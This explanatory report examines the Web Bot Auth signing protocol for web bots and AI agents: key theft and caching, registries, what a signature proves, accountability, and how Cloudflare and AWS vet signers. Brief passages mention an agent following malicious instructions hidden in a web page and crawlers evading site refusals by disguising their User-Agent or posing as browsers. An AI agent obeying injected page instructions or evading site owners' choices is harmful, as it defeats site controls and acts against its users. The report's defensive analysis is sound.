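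Identifying agents by address also causes trouble when a host's customers share one directory. The site treats them as a single agent, so one customer's abuse can get the rest blocked. Singh reports that at least one widely deployed verifier does treat all the keys in a directory as belonging to one agent. The simplest remedy is for the host to give each customer a subdomain with its own directory, which works with existing verifiers.

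### A theft with a 24-hour cache

Suppose a verifier fetches an operator's directory at 9:00 on Monday and may keep the copy for 24 hours. At 9:05 a thief copies the private key from one of the operator's machines. The operator notices and removes the public key from the directory at 9:10. The verifier keeps using its saved copy, so it accepts signatures made with the stolen key until 9:00 on Tuesday, another 23 hours and 50 minutes. At two pages a second, the thief can fetch 171,600 pages in that time.

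Verifiers stop accepting a removed key at different times, depending on when they last fetched the directory. If their fetches were spread evenly over the day, half of them still accept the key 12 hours after its removal. A verifier with no stored copy rejects the key immediately because it fetches the new file, which doesn't contain the key.

A stolen signature is a much smaller loss than a stolen key. A signature that lasts one minute and is captured at 9:05 is useless after 9:06, whatever verifiers have stored. A thief with the private key can sign new requests to any site, for any page or action, and choose when they expire.

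Meunier and Major define no revocation mechanism, so verifiers can't be told that a key is bad before their cached copies expire. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that takes effect sooner. But short lifetimes don't stop a thief who can use the key to make a new signature every minute, so the operator has to wait for the cached copies to expire.

The operator's replacement key may shorten the wait at some sites. When the agent sends a request signed with a key the verifier doesn't have, the verifier may fetch the directory again and replace its old copy, which removes the stolen key. Meunier and Major don't suggest this, and they write that an agent has no way to reach verifiers early. It also works only if the verifier fetches the file before its copy is stale, which the draft permits but doesn't require.

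A shorter cache lifetime is more dependable. Singh recommends a few minutes for hosted directories, where customers withdraw keys routinely, and uses 300 seconds. In the example, the thief would then have at most five minutes after the key's removal, enough for 600 pages. Each busy verifier would fetch the directory up to 288 times a day instead of once, but the file is small, and the server doesn't have to resend it if it hasn't changed. The extra requests look worthwhile for an operator whose signature gives it access to pages that others can't see.

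### When the directory is down

When a verifier's copy of the directory expires, the directory may fail to load again. Meunier and Major forbid the verifier to delete stored keys just because the directory failed to load, since a crash at the operator would then withdraw the operator's keys everywhere at once. A key counts as removed only if the directory loads correctly and doesn't list it.

If an operator in a hurry responds to a theft by deleting the whole file, verifiers get status 404, "Not Found", which they must treat as a failed fetch. The operator instead has to publish a working directory without the stolen key, even if that directory then lists no keys.

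The rule also gives the thief a reason to attack the directory. Meunier and Major don't make clear how long a verifier may keep using an expired copy during an outage. If it does so indefinitely, a thief can keep a stolen key working by keeping the directory offline. If it stops as soon as the copy expires, a long outage shuts out the honest agent, and so does a short one if the cache lasts only five minutes. A verifier should probably use the old copy for a fixed time and then mark the operator's requests "unverified".

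### Registries and the Signature Agent Card

A site can use the `Signature-Agent` header to find an operator's keys only after the agent sends a request. Guerreiro and colleagues propose registries, which a site can load in advance. A registry is a text file with one entry per line, usually the address of a key directory. The site fetches these directories and has the keys before the agent's first request. It could also refuse to fetch anything else, so that unknown agents could not choose which addresses it connects to.

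An entry can also lead to a Signature Agent Card, a JSON file in which an operator describes its agent. The card is an OAuth metadata document with an extra section for bots, and nearly every field is optional:

- **Identity:** `client_id` is the card's own web address and `client_name` is the agent's name. `client_uri` leads to a page about the agent, and other fields give its User-Agent text and the name it answers to in robots.txt.
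- **Contact:** `contacts` is normally an email address.
- **Purpose:** `purpose` might be "search". `trigger` is `fetcher` if a user set off the request and `crawler` if the agent scans by itself.
- **Request rate:** `rate-expectation` in the sample card is 10 requests a second on average and 100 at most. `rate-control` explains how a site can slow the agent down.
- **Robots.txt:** `rfc9309-compliance` is true if the operator claims to obey the file. If the field is missing, sites should assume false.
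- **Keys:** `jwks_uri` gives the address of the key set, or `jwks` contains the keys.

The `client_id` must exactly match the address from which the site fetched the card, so a copy on another domain fails. An attacker could still write a new card that points to Google's keys. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore advise sites to ignore any key at a card's `jwks_uri` unless the directory has a valid signature for that key. This rule is stricter than the one in the protocol draft.

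A card shows only that whoever controls the address published it. An operator can promise 10 requests a second and send 1,000. Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites from treating the card's fields as verified behaviour. The promise is still useful because the site can compare it with its own logs and write to a contact address if the two don't match.

Anyone can run a registry, whether as a file on GitHub, a list on a public server or a service that requires a login. The proposal doesn't require operators to pass any test to be listed. In *Registry*, their slides for the November 2025 meeting, Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci (2025) described the lists as curated and wrote, "Clients trust the maintainer." They wanted no single root of trust, so two registries may disagree about the same agent. A maintainer can sign its list to show who published it, but the signature doesn't show how carefully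 anyone checked the entries. Some CDNs vet signers under their own policies, and some proposed registries check an operator's legal identity.

A registry that hands out copies of keys can delay the withdrawal of a stolen one. If the maintainer publishes a new list once a week, a stolen key may stay on it for a week after the operator removes it from the agent's directory. A registry that lists only the addresses of directories adds no such delay, because each site still fetches the directories itself. Guerreiro and colleagues sketch notices that a registry could send when it adds or removes an entry. These would help a site drop a whole agent quickly, but they don't cover the removal of a single key from an agent's directory.

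The registry proposal is well behind the protocol it supplements. At the November 2025 meeting, several participants questioned what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2025), the version current at the time, had expired by late April 2026, and the three later revived it. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting gave 40 minutes to the protocol draft and did not list the registry. On 1 September the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own document.

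The registry draft remains an individual proposal. Its fourth revision, from October 2026, still has placeholders for the request-rate format, the test examples and most of the privacy section. The third revision renamed the field that holds the keys, and the fourth changed the robots.txt field to a true or false value. An operator can publish a card today but will probably have to edit it as the draft changes.

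## What does a valid signature prove about the operator?

A shop that finds a valid signature on a request has learned a few definite things, and it is easy to read more into the result. Suppose an order for shoes arrives from an agent whose keys are at `shopbot.example`. The shop might draw any of these conclusions, from the weakest to the strongest:

| What the shop might conclude | Does the signature establish it? | What other evidence could |
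|---|---|---|
| Someone who holds the private key signed these parts of the request | Yes | None needed |
| The address in the request published the matching public key | Yes, once the verifier has obtained the key from that address | None needed |
| Whoever controls the domain stands behind the key | Only if the key is in a directory at the reserved path | A statement from the domain's owner |
| A particular organisation controls the domain | No | Registration records, the organisation's own documentation or a certificate |
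| That organisation accepts responsibility for the agent | No | A contract, an accepted policy or a law |
| A user authorised the order | No | The user's login, confirmation or signed instruction |
| The order is harmless | No | The shop's own limits and observations |

Meunier and Major also say that a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the message. They say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, and they leave those judgements to each site.

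### Where the protocol's evidence runs out

"Someone who holds the private key" is necessarily a loose description. It includes the operator, every machine the operator has copied the key to, and anyone who has stolen it.

The address in the `Signature-Agent` header is an unverified claim until the verifier links it to the key. Meunier and Major forbid sites from applying any policy to an address before then. Even a successful fetch shows only what the server published at that moment.

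A domain can also change owners. If a company stops paying for its domain name, someone else can register it and publish new keys at the same address. To a site this looks like a routine key replacement, so the new owner may inherit the old owner's access. Meunier and Major warn that whoever runs an address may not be "the same party everyone knows about".

Names are even easier to exploit. The copier from the earlier examples, who wants a shop's whole catalogue, could register `googlebot-search.example` and sign from there. Every check would pass, and a hurried site owner might read the log entry as a visit from Google. The Signature Agent Card proposed for registries doesn't prevent this, because the operator writes the card and chooses the name on it. The site owner can compare the domain with the one in Google's documentation, but checking a more obscure company means looking elsewhere,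 perhaps to a certificate issuer that checks legal identity.

Knowing which organisation signed a request doesn't show that the organisation is accountable for it. Guerreiro and colleagues define signature agents to include services that forward other people's requests, so the signer of a request may only be passing it on. Cloudflare treats accepting duties as a separate requirement, so an agent must comply with a written policy as well as have valid signatures to enter its "signed agent" category.

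A signature also does not show that the user consented. Even when an agent and the remote browser it works through both sign the same request, Meunier and Major rule out treating the browser's signature as evidence of authorisation.

An honest company with a real customer can still send a harmful request. Its agent may follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and the company's software will sign the resulting order as usual. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) concludes that no single badge makes an agent trustworthy. Loosemore wants services to add their own safeguards to consequential actions: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These protect against a hijacked agent as well as a dishonest one.

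### A firm that comes back under another name

Suppose the copier stops imitating Google and founds a firm. The firm registers `fresh1.example`, publishes a key at the reserved path and signs every request correctly. The shop has never seen the domain and lets it in. The firm ignores the shop's robots.txt and crawls much too fast, so the shop blocks it after 5,000 pages.

The block works better than an IP block would, because it still holds if the firm rents new servers or replaces its keys.

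The next day the firm registers `fresh2.example`, generates a new key and signs correctly again. The shop's verifier reports a valid signature from a domain with no history. Nothing in the protocol connects the new domain to the blocked one. Even if the firm published its old key at the new domain, Meunier and Major say that a verifier that recognises a key under one domain cannot infer anything about the same key under another. The shop might notice a familiar crawling pattern or network, but it would then be guessing, as it did before signatures.

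Even without a second domain, the firm can stop signing and present itself as an ordinary browser, which Chen and colleagues found is enough to avoid most refusals.

A blocked operator loses any access its name had beyond what a stranger gets, and it has to buy a new name to return. For Google that is a large loss. The shop may let Googlebot see pages that it hides from unknown bots, and under a new name Googlebot would have to persuade site after site to do the same. The firm loses only about $10, a typical price for registering a domain for a year. Signing therefore holds honest operators to good behaviour only because it gives them access they could lose, and it does little to deter an operator that never wanted to be recognised.

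### The parts of accountability

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent that does anything consequential. If it overspends or buys the wrong thing, someone has to work out who bears the cost. That takes more than a name. An operator is accountable to a site if:

- someone can find the party behind the agent,
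- the site has a record that it can attribute to that party, and
- the site, or a court acting for it, can impose a sanction that the party cannot easily escape.

The firm fails most of this test. The shop can attribute its record only to a domain, and because domain registrars often hide their customers' names, it may be unable to find the firm without legal help. The sanction also lasted only a day. Google would pass, mainly because it has offices, lawyers and a search business that depends on access to websites, rather than because of cryptography. The signature provides the record and makes it harder for an impostor to add entries to it.

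Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues more generally that a system for governing access to the internet can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Anyone with a domain can use Web Bot Auth, and nobody has to give a legal name. By this argument, it shouldn't produce accountability on its own, and the firm's quick return is expected. The closest precedent Cloudflare finds for combining anonymity with accountability is the certificate system for websites, where issuing authorities follow common policies and public logs record what they issue. Cloudflare sees no equivalent for clients.

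### Making a new name expensive

The shop can make the firm's trick cost more without learning who is behind it. Suppose the catalogue has 100,000 pages. If the shop blocks each new domain after 5,000 pages, the firm needs 20 domains, which cost about $200. If the shop allows each newcomer only 100 pages until it has a month of good conduct behind it, the firm needs 1,000 domains and about $10,000, or a lot of patience. (A patient firm could behave well for a month and then take everything overnight, so the shop needs some limit on established signers too.)

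This only works if the shop makes sensible choices about which domains to count as one operator. The owner of `fresh1.example` can create any number of subdomains for free, and each can have its own key directory and so its own identity under the protocol. If the shop treats all subdomains of a domain as one operator, it will punish unrelated customers for one another's behaviour at hosting services that give each customer a subdomain, as Singh recommends. Low limits for newcomers also restrict honest new operators, because the shop cannot tell them apart from the firm on their first day.

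Charging for access avoids some of these problems. At one cent a page, the catalogue costs the firm $1,000 whether it uses one name or a thousand. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists payment and third-party certification among the conditions a site could set without necessarily tying a bot to a real-world identity.

Sharing records between shops would help more than anything one shop can do alone. If misconduct at one shop counted against the firm at every other, the firm could copy far fewer pages with each domain. Meunier and Major's protocol defines no way for one site to share its assessment of an agent with another. A CDN can act on what it sees across its customers, and its admission process can slow down newcomers. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical blog post, Cloudflare's programs require an application, compliance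 with a policy and a minimum volume of traffic. A newly registered domain has no traffic, so it can't meet that minimum. Checking the operator's legal identity makes it more expensive still to start again with a new domain, although in many places a copier can register a company for little money.

### What a signed log is worth as evidence

Suppose the shop wants to prove to an outsider, such as a court, that the firm took its catalogue. The shop has a log of signed requests, but the outsider has to consider that the shop might be lying, so it matters a great deal which components of each request were signed.

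If the firm's signatures cover only the shop's name, the log proves very little, because the shop could attach one genuine signature to 100,000 invented requests and every entry would pass the check. If each signature covers the action and the full address of the page, entries for 100,000 different pages need 100,000 different signatures, which only someone with the private key could have made.

Repeated entries for one page are weaker evidence, because a thief or the shop could have replayed an earlier request. A fresh nonce in each signature makes it possible to count the genuine requests. Without nonces, genuine repeat requests can look like copies, because Ed25519 always produces the same signature from the same text and key. An agent that requests one page twice within the same second, with the same settings, sends two identical signatures.

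Unless the signature covers a hash of the request's content, the shop can show that the agent submitted something to the order page, but not whether the order was for two pairs of shoes or two hundred. The signature also doesn't cover the shop's response. It is evidence that the agent asked for the catalogue, but the shop needs other records to show that the agent received it.

The evidence of when a request was signed is weaker than it looks. The signer sets the `created` value and can enter any time, and only the shop vouches for the arrival time in the log. A site that cares about timing can send the agent a nonce the site has chosen and ask for a signature that includes it, so that the signature can't be older than the nonce.

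The shop also has to show that the key belonged to the firm's domain on the day of the request, but the firm may have removed the key from its directory by the time of a dispute. The obvious evidence is a saved copy of the directory. Meunier and Major require any signature on a directory to have creation and expiry dates, because without them it would link the key to the domain at some unstated time.

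The holder of the key signs the directory that lists it, so a dishonest shop could forge all the evidence. It could generate its own key pair, write a directory listing the public key under the firm's domain, and sign the directory with the matching private key. The encrypted connection proves that a domain served a file, but only to whoever made the connection. An outsider who sees a saved copy months later would want an independent record, such as one from a CDN or web archive that fetched the same directory at the time.

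Shared keys give the operator a further defence. A signature identifies a key, so if an operator uses one key for both its search crawler and its shopping assistant, the log doesn't show which of them placed an order. Meunier and Major advise operators to give each agent its own key and its own directory. If dozens of machines or contractors hold the same key, the operator can plausibly say that somebody else used it. An operator could also publish its private key after an order, which would let anyone produce backdated signatures. The shop would then have trouble showing that its log was older than the leak, unless it had already given a copy to someone else.

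Most complaints won't need this much proof. An operator that wants to keep its good name can check the shop's complaint against its own records, and a signed log of the exact requests makes that easy. In court, a log with narrow signatures, nonces and an independent copy of the directory would be strong evidence that the requests were signed with that key. The shop would still have to connect the key to people and money by ordinary means, such as payment records.

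### What a missing signature shows

A missing signature doesn't help a site tell whether a request came from a person, a bot whose operator has never heard of the standard, or an agent that is hiding.

A missing signature doesn't expose impostors when an operator has only begun to sign. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, cites findings from DataDome, a bot-protection company, that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and that few carry a signature yet. As an illustration, suppose 90% of the requests under Muse's name are genuine and Meta signs 5% of those. Out of 1,000 requests, 45 are genuine and signed, 855 are genuine and unsigned, and 100 are fakes, which can't have a valid signature. An unsigned request is then genuine 855 times out of 955, or 89.5% of the time, compared with 90% for all requests.

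If Meta signed every request, an unsigned one under Muse's name would almost certainly be fake. But a site could conclude this only if it knew that Meta signed everything, and Meunier and Major's draft has no field where operators can promise to do so. In email, domain owners can use DMARC to ask recipients to reject messages that use their domain's name but fail authentication.

A site may still refuse unsigned requests based on how much risk it will accept, without assuming anything about who sent them. Loosemore's briefing recommends "No signature, no entry" when an agent asks for something consequential. Loosemore points out that this rule misses many agents, because an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look to the service like the customer.

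### Identity or intent

At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity at all or use it as a proxy for behaviour. According to the IETF minutes, Cooper thought it seemed a poor proxy. Cloudflare, which employs one of the protocol's two authors, makes a similar point: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A site wants to know whether traffic is an attack, or whether a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify its load, and Cloudflare says that these questions "require knowing intent and behavior". In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) makes the same criticism of the identity systems now being built for AI agents, which identify a visitor but do not establish whether a site should admit it.

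Nottingham finds that only some of the uses imply a real-world identity. A site can separate bots from people in its statistics without knowing any real-world entity, and it can also limit heavy traffic this way if it treats abuse as a matter of behaviour. Lists of allowed and forbidden bots imply some real-world identity, and serving different content to a particular bot usually does too. An audit may not need a name, but many uses of its results do.

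The reply to Cooper is that a site can observe requests but not intent. The best guide to a sender's next request is its past behavior, so the site needs a way to recognize the sender. IP addresses are a poor way to do this, as the Community Science Institute found when bots spread their requests over many addresses. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation from the company's abuse-prevention service, says that anti-abuse providers will naturally attach reputation to the operator's identity. According to IETF (2025) minutes, a speaker at the July 2025 meeting suggested passing a bot's verified identity on to a CDN's customers, who could track whether the bot respected robots.txt and decide for themselves.

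This reply seems right, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes want. Reputation needs a stable label, such as a domain, but not a legal name. It also predicts behaviour only as long as the holder values the label, and the firm with the $10 domains didn't value them.

An operator's legal name matters most when a site can't see the behaviour it cares about. Cloudflare notes that a publisher can't tell whether a page it has served will go into one person's private report or train a model for a million users. Crawlers collecting pages for either purpose may behave equally well on the site. The publisher therefore has to rely on the operator's promise about how the page will be used, and that promise is worth much more if the publisher can find and sue the operator.

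The working group's charter excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking their reputations. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes dropping the stable name in favour of a system that would let sites distinguish wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. Nottingham, replying to Cooper in November, saw useful properties in identity but also a risk of centralisation, because reputations build up over time and give an advantage to bots that already have them.

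## How do content-delivery networks decide which signers to accept?

A CDN sees the same signer at every site it serves, so it can judge an operator once and apply the result to all of them. Since 2022, Cloudflare has published a list of the bots it accepts, which it calls verified bots. The protocol lets an operator sign without permission, but at Cloudflare a signature has little effect unless the operator is registered. Cloudflare looks for the key among those it already knows and, if it isn't there, falls back on its older ways of identifying bots.

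### Applying to Cloudflare

Suppose the company that runs `shopbot.example` wants sites behind Cloudflare to recognise its shopping agent. It creates an Ed25519 key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at the reserved path. The September draft made it optional for the directory to carry a signature for each key, but Cloudflare still requires these signatures so that nobody can copy the directory and apply in the company's name. The company then opens a Cloudflare account, which can be free, and submits the directory's address on a form.

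Cloudflare rebuilt the form in August 2026 around BotBase, its directory of known bots. According to Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, the applicant now makes three declarations:

- **What the bot does.** The applicant can tick several behaviours, such as search, training, price collection or acting for a user.
- **What it keeps.** The levels are `immediate` (store nothing), `reference` (index, excerpt and link back) and `full` (summarise and reproduce).
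- **Who directs it.** A bot is "direct" if its operator decides what it does, and "intermediary" if it carries out other people's requests.

A member of Cloudflare's staff used to compare every application with an internal rubric. The yearly number of applications has grown about sevenfold since 2023, so software now does the first review. It checks whether the bot duplicates one already in the directory, whether its User-Agent pattern is specific enough not to overlap with another bot's, and whether its proof of identity works. For `shopbot.example`, the last check means validating a signature. If everything passes, Cloudflare can add the bot to the directory immediately. Otherwise, the software flags the problem and a person reviews the application.

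The applicant can follow all this in Cloudflare's dashboard, but sources conflict on whether the dashboard explains a rejection. Laxman promises that it will show the reason and the steps to fix it. According to *Verified bots*, Cloudflare's policy page for the program, the dashboard does not show the reason and applicants should contact Support.

### The written policy

To be verified, a bot must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent, or reverse DNS. Operators who don't sign can therefore still qualify. The bot must also avoid abusive behaviour, which means obeying robots.txt, keeping to "reasonable request rates" and not having been caught evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites. The policy gives no figure for a reasonable rate.

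Cloudflare's newer policy also no longer sets a minimum amount of traffic. Its older *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare needed to find the bot in sampled data. A crawler that fetches two pages a second makes 1,000 requests in under nine minutes, so the rule mainly kept out small tools and new ones. Agent Community complained about this sort of threshold in August 2025. Without a minimum, an operator can apply with a domain it registered yesterday. This helps honest newcomers, but it also helps the copier's firm, which changes domains after every block.

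Cloudflare gives these examples of breaches that get a service removed:

- The operator lists IP addresses that other services also use.
- It adds a block of addresses that it didn't declare when it applied.
- An attacker breaks into its addresses.
- It leaves vulnerabilities in its service unpatched.
- The bot's traffic doesn't match its declared purpose.
- An AI crawler ignores the `crawl-delay` line in robots.txt, which asks for a pause between requests.

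Half of these concern IP addresses and make little sense for a bot that proves its identity with a signature. None mentions a stolen signing key, although the one about unpatched vulnerabilities might cover how it was stolen. The list seems to have been written for the older methods.

A bot's verified status also depends on what happens to the pages it fetches. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026), which announced Cloudflare's current system, says that bots that reproduce pages in full can't be verified, and that a bot that abuses a site's stated limits on reuse will lose its verified status. These rules are hard to enforce because Cloudflare can count a bot's requests but can't see what the operator does with a page after it leaves the network.

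A check at admission is weak evidence of how a bot will behave a year later. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that keeps evaluating whether verified bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a site replies with status 429. Both are sensible tests because Cloudflare can observe the behavior directly and an operator can't pass them by filling in a form.

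Cloudflare has removed at least one well-known company, the AI search firm Perplexity, from its verified list. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of changing its User-Agent and rotating its IP addresses to get around sites that had refused its crawlers. Cloudflare also added new detection methods to the rules it manages for customers. The removal may explain why Watanabe and Nakayashiki found no verified request under the name Perplexity-User in their 2026 logs. But Cloudflare's policy page still uses Perplexity-User as an example of a verified AI assistant, so either Cloudflare has readmitted it or the page is out of date.

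### What became of signed agents

Cloudflare introduced signed agents in August 2025 to separate bots that work for their operator from agents that work for a user. GPTBot fetches pages for OpenAI, so it belonged with the verified bots. A remote browser hosted by Browserbase goes where the company's customers send it, so it became a signed agent. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

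The two lists also had different entry rules. A verified bot could use any of the accepted proofs of identity, but a signed agent had to use Web Bot Auth and follow a policy specific to signed agents. Cloudflare gave two of its own products as examples. Browser Rendering, a remote browser that customers control, did not qualify as a verified bot. URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but did qualify, because Cloudflare directs it and it signs with a separate key.

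Cloudflare merged the lists on 1 July 2026, announcing in the policy that "Signed agents are now Verified". It now marks the old distinction with the label "direct" or "intermediary". Some of Cloudflare's technical documentation still uses the term "signed agents", as does Amazon's, but an operator no longer applies for that status separately.

The merger broadened the meaning of "verified." For a direct bot, the label covers the party that decides what the bot does, but for an intermediary it covers only the platform. Cloudflare warns site owners that they may trust the platform but not everyone who uses it, and is experimenting with a header that would give the site more information about who is behind a request.

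### What a site owner can do with a verified request

After checking a signature, Cloudflare marks the request as verified, and the site's owner can write rules based on that mark or the bot's category. A library could let in every bot in the "Academic Research" category, which includes the crawlers of the Library of Congress and the Bibliothèque nationale de France. A shop could limit how many pages each verified bot may fetch, or challenge bots it doubts. Cloudflare has also announced a tool for charging selected visitors, as *The Batch*'s *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports.

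Customers on Cloudflare's Enterprise bot-management plan can look up a bot in BotBase, copy its identification number and write a rule for that bot alone. BotBase itself doesn't block anything. Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) describes a second tool, which compares how many pages an operator crawls with how many visitors it sends back over a day, a week or 30 days. The comparison gives a publisher some evidence about whether an operator is worth admitting, which a signature can't provide.

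Everyone else, including customers on the free plan, can use Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* to set separate policies for search, training and agents acting for a user. They can allow each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertisements. A block covers the verified bots in that category and some unverified bots that behave similarly.

In August Cloudflare added a milder option, "disallow", which puts the owner's choice in the site's robots.txt. Cloudflare keeps the file's list of names up to date from BotBase, as its *Say it once* explains. An operator that uses one crawler for both search and training can offer a second robots.txt name that covers only training. A site can then refuse training under that name and still appear in search results. But robots.txt is a request, so this works only if the operator honours it.

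### The defaults

The default matters more than most of these choices. The trade outlet PPC Land cites Cloudflare figures from June 2024, when AI bots visited about 39% of the top million sites on its network and only 2.98% blocked or challenged them. Blocking took more effort then, but the figures suggest that few owners seek out the settings.

Before July 2026, Cloudflare allowed every verified bot by default. Now verification only makes a bot eligible, and its category decides the rest. Cloudflare announced new defaults for 15 September and changed part of the plan before that date:

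| Visitor | Default |
|---|---|
| Verified search crawler | Allow |
| Verified agent acting for a user | Block on pages with advertisements, for domains new to Cloudflare |
| Training crawler | Disallow through robots.txt, for domains funded by advertising |
| Crawler used for both search and training | Allow for search if the operator discloses enough about its use; otherwise block where the site disallows training |
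| Bot that Cloudflare recognises but has not verified | Block |

The July plan was harsher than the August revision on crawlers with more than one use. Lee and Becker said that from 15 September, any customer who blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because those crawlers collect pages for training as well as another purpose. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the August revision, under which sites that carry advertising disallow training by default and only crawlers that disclose too little are blocked.

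The second row of the table complicates the case for signing. The company behind `shopbot.example` can publish its keys, pass Cloudflare's review and behave perfectly, and Cloudflare will still block its agent from any page with advertisements at a new site whose owner hasn't changed the settings. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. That's fair to publishers, but it means an agent can be easier to block if it identifies itself honestly. The default also adds to the temptation to pose as an ordinary browser. In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced that site owners would get further controls over personal agents.

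### Other networks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has made nearly the opposite choice. Its web firewall, AWS WAF, filters requests to sites that customers run on Amazon's servers. When the firewall began checking Web Bot Auth signatures in November 2025, AWS (2025) said that it "now automatically allows verified AI agent traffic". By default, Cloudflare could therefore block a shopping agent's signed request at a new site while Amazon's firewall allowed the same request at another.

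The checks belong to a set of rules called Bot Control, and the owner needs version 4.0 or later, according to Classmethod's *AWS WAF now supports Web Bot Auth (WBA)* (2025). Bot Control attaches one of four labels to a signed request, as AWS explains in its guide:

- `verified`: the signature matches a key in the public directory.
- `invalid`: the request has a signature, but the check failed.
- `expired`: the key has expired.
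- `unknown_bot`: the directory doesn't contain the key.

Amazon's labels are close to the division that Meunier and Major ask for, since `unknown_bot` separates a missing key from a failed check. The labels describe only the cryptography, so `verified` doesn't show the site owner whether a bot follows robots.txt or how often it sends requests. Cloudflare's use of "verified" also includes a judgement about conduct.

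Amazon also keeps its own list. Bot Control doesn't block bots that Amazon knows to be "common and verifiable", and it labels each with its name, according to AWS's *Bot Control example*. To block one, a site owner has to add a rule that runs after Bot Control and looks for that name, as AWS describes in a companion example. Anyone who wants a new bot classified has to ask through AWS's support centre. Amazon publishes only part of how its rules work, to avoid helping people get around them.

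Smaller providers leave more of the decision to the site. DataDome, the bot-protection company that spotted Meta's signed requests, validates the signature on each request and lets its customer apply a policy to the platform that sent it. Edge Network, a hosting company, gives the site the signer's domain and a score for how human the visitor seems. Its sample code sends visitors with a verified signature to the site's API, admits other visitors as people if they score at least 40, and blocks everyone else. The code doesn't check the signer's domain, so a site that copied it unchanged would treat any other verified signer the same as Google. To be selective, the site's owner has to add a list of acceptable domains or get one from somebody else.

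An operator can use the same keys with all of these companies, but each company must accept it separately. `shopbot.example` would have to apply to Cloudflare through its form and to Amazon through its support centre, and Amazon has no obligation to consider Cloudflare's approval. Similarly, PPC Land says that declarations in BotBase have force only on sites behind Cloudflare and are just assertions elsewhere.

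Networks can share some information about signers. Cloudflare publishes its directory, and an entry can include the operator's name, whether access is direct or intermediary, and the address of the key directory, as in Cloudflare's entry for one of its own bots. Another network could copy those addresses, but it would be relying on Cloudflare's judgement about which operators to list. Cloudflare and Amazon have also cooperated on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents. Cloudflare needed to register the keys of AgentCore's customers in bulk, which led to its proposal for registries.

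### What the vetting adds to a signature

Cloudflare's program adds a review, a policy and a sanction, of which the review adds the least. The software confirms that the applicant can sign, but any verifier would learn that from the first request. Comparing User-Agent patterns is more useful, because it should stop an impersonator from registering `googlebot-search.example` under Googlebot's User-Agent. But neither Laxman's account of the checks nor the policy mentions proof of legal identity. A firm that Cloudflare removed could therefore apply again with a new domain and a new account, and the automatic checks would probably accept it.

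The signing protocol doesn't require crawlers to obey robots.txt, but the policy makes this a condition of verified status. The policy also gives the site a declared purpose to compare with the bot's behaviour.

A CDN can impose a stronger sanction than a single site can, because it can remove a signer's trusted status on all the sites it serves at once. Suppose a firm wants to copy the catalogues of 50 shops, and each shop blocks a new domain after 5,000 pages. If the shops act separately, the firm can copy 250,000 pages with one $10 domain. If all 50 rely on a CDN that removes the firm after 5,000 pages in total, it can copy only 5,000 with the same domain. No CDN will react that fast every time, so the real figure lies between the two. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

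Removal from the list seems to be a real penalty for a company with a reputation to protect. Perplexity can't easily change its identity, and it lost its place at every site that relied on Cloudflare's list. A firm without a reputation to protect can register another domain and fill in a form. PPC Land observes that automated verification does nothing about traffic from operators who never apply.

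### The gatekeeper problem

A sanction that reaches a fifth of the web gives the company imposing it a lot of power. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, describes signed agents as an index of crawlers and agents that Cloudflare itself would verify and approve. Agent Community accepts the signing standard as the right foundation but objects to what Cloudflare has built on it. If the widely accepted mark of a good agent depends on one network's registry and policy, new and niche agents start at a disadvantage. The critics also noticed that Cloudflare removed bots from the list when their traffic dropped off and restored them when it returned. They accept that Cloudflare's customers benefit from this curation as quality control, but consider it gatekeeping for everyone else.

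Cloudflare also competes with some of the companies it judges, including Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell remote browsers as it does. There's no sign that it favored its own product, Browser Rendering, in 2025, when that product got the same classification as its rivals. But Cloudflare writes the policy and decides who has broken it, and the policy describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

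The handling of Googlebot suggests that large operators have more say in the rules than small ones. In July Cloudflare planned to treat the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft as training bots wherever a customer blocked training. On 15 September, the day the plan was due to take effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation and a model shared with those three companies. Sites could now refuse training without disappearing from search. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple already honoured such refusals, while Bing's support for them in robots.txt was still pending. This is probably better for site owners than the original plan, since few of them can do without a place in Google's search results. But Cloudflare probably would not have worked out a new designation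 with the operator of a little-known crawler.

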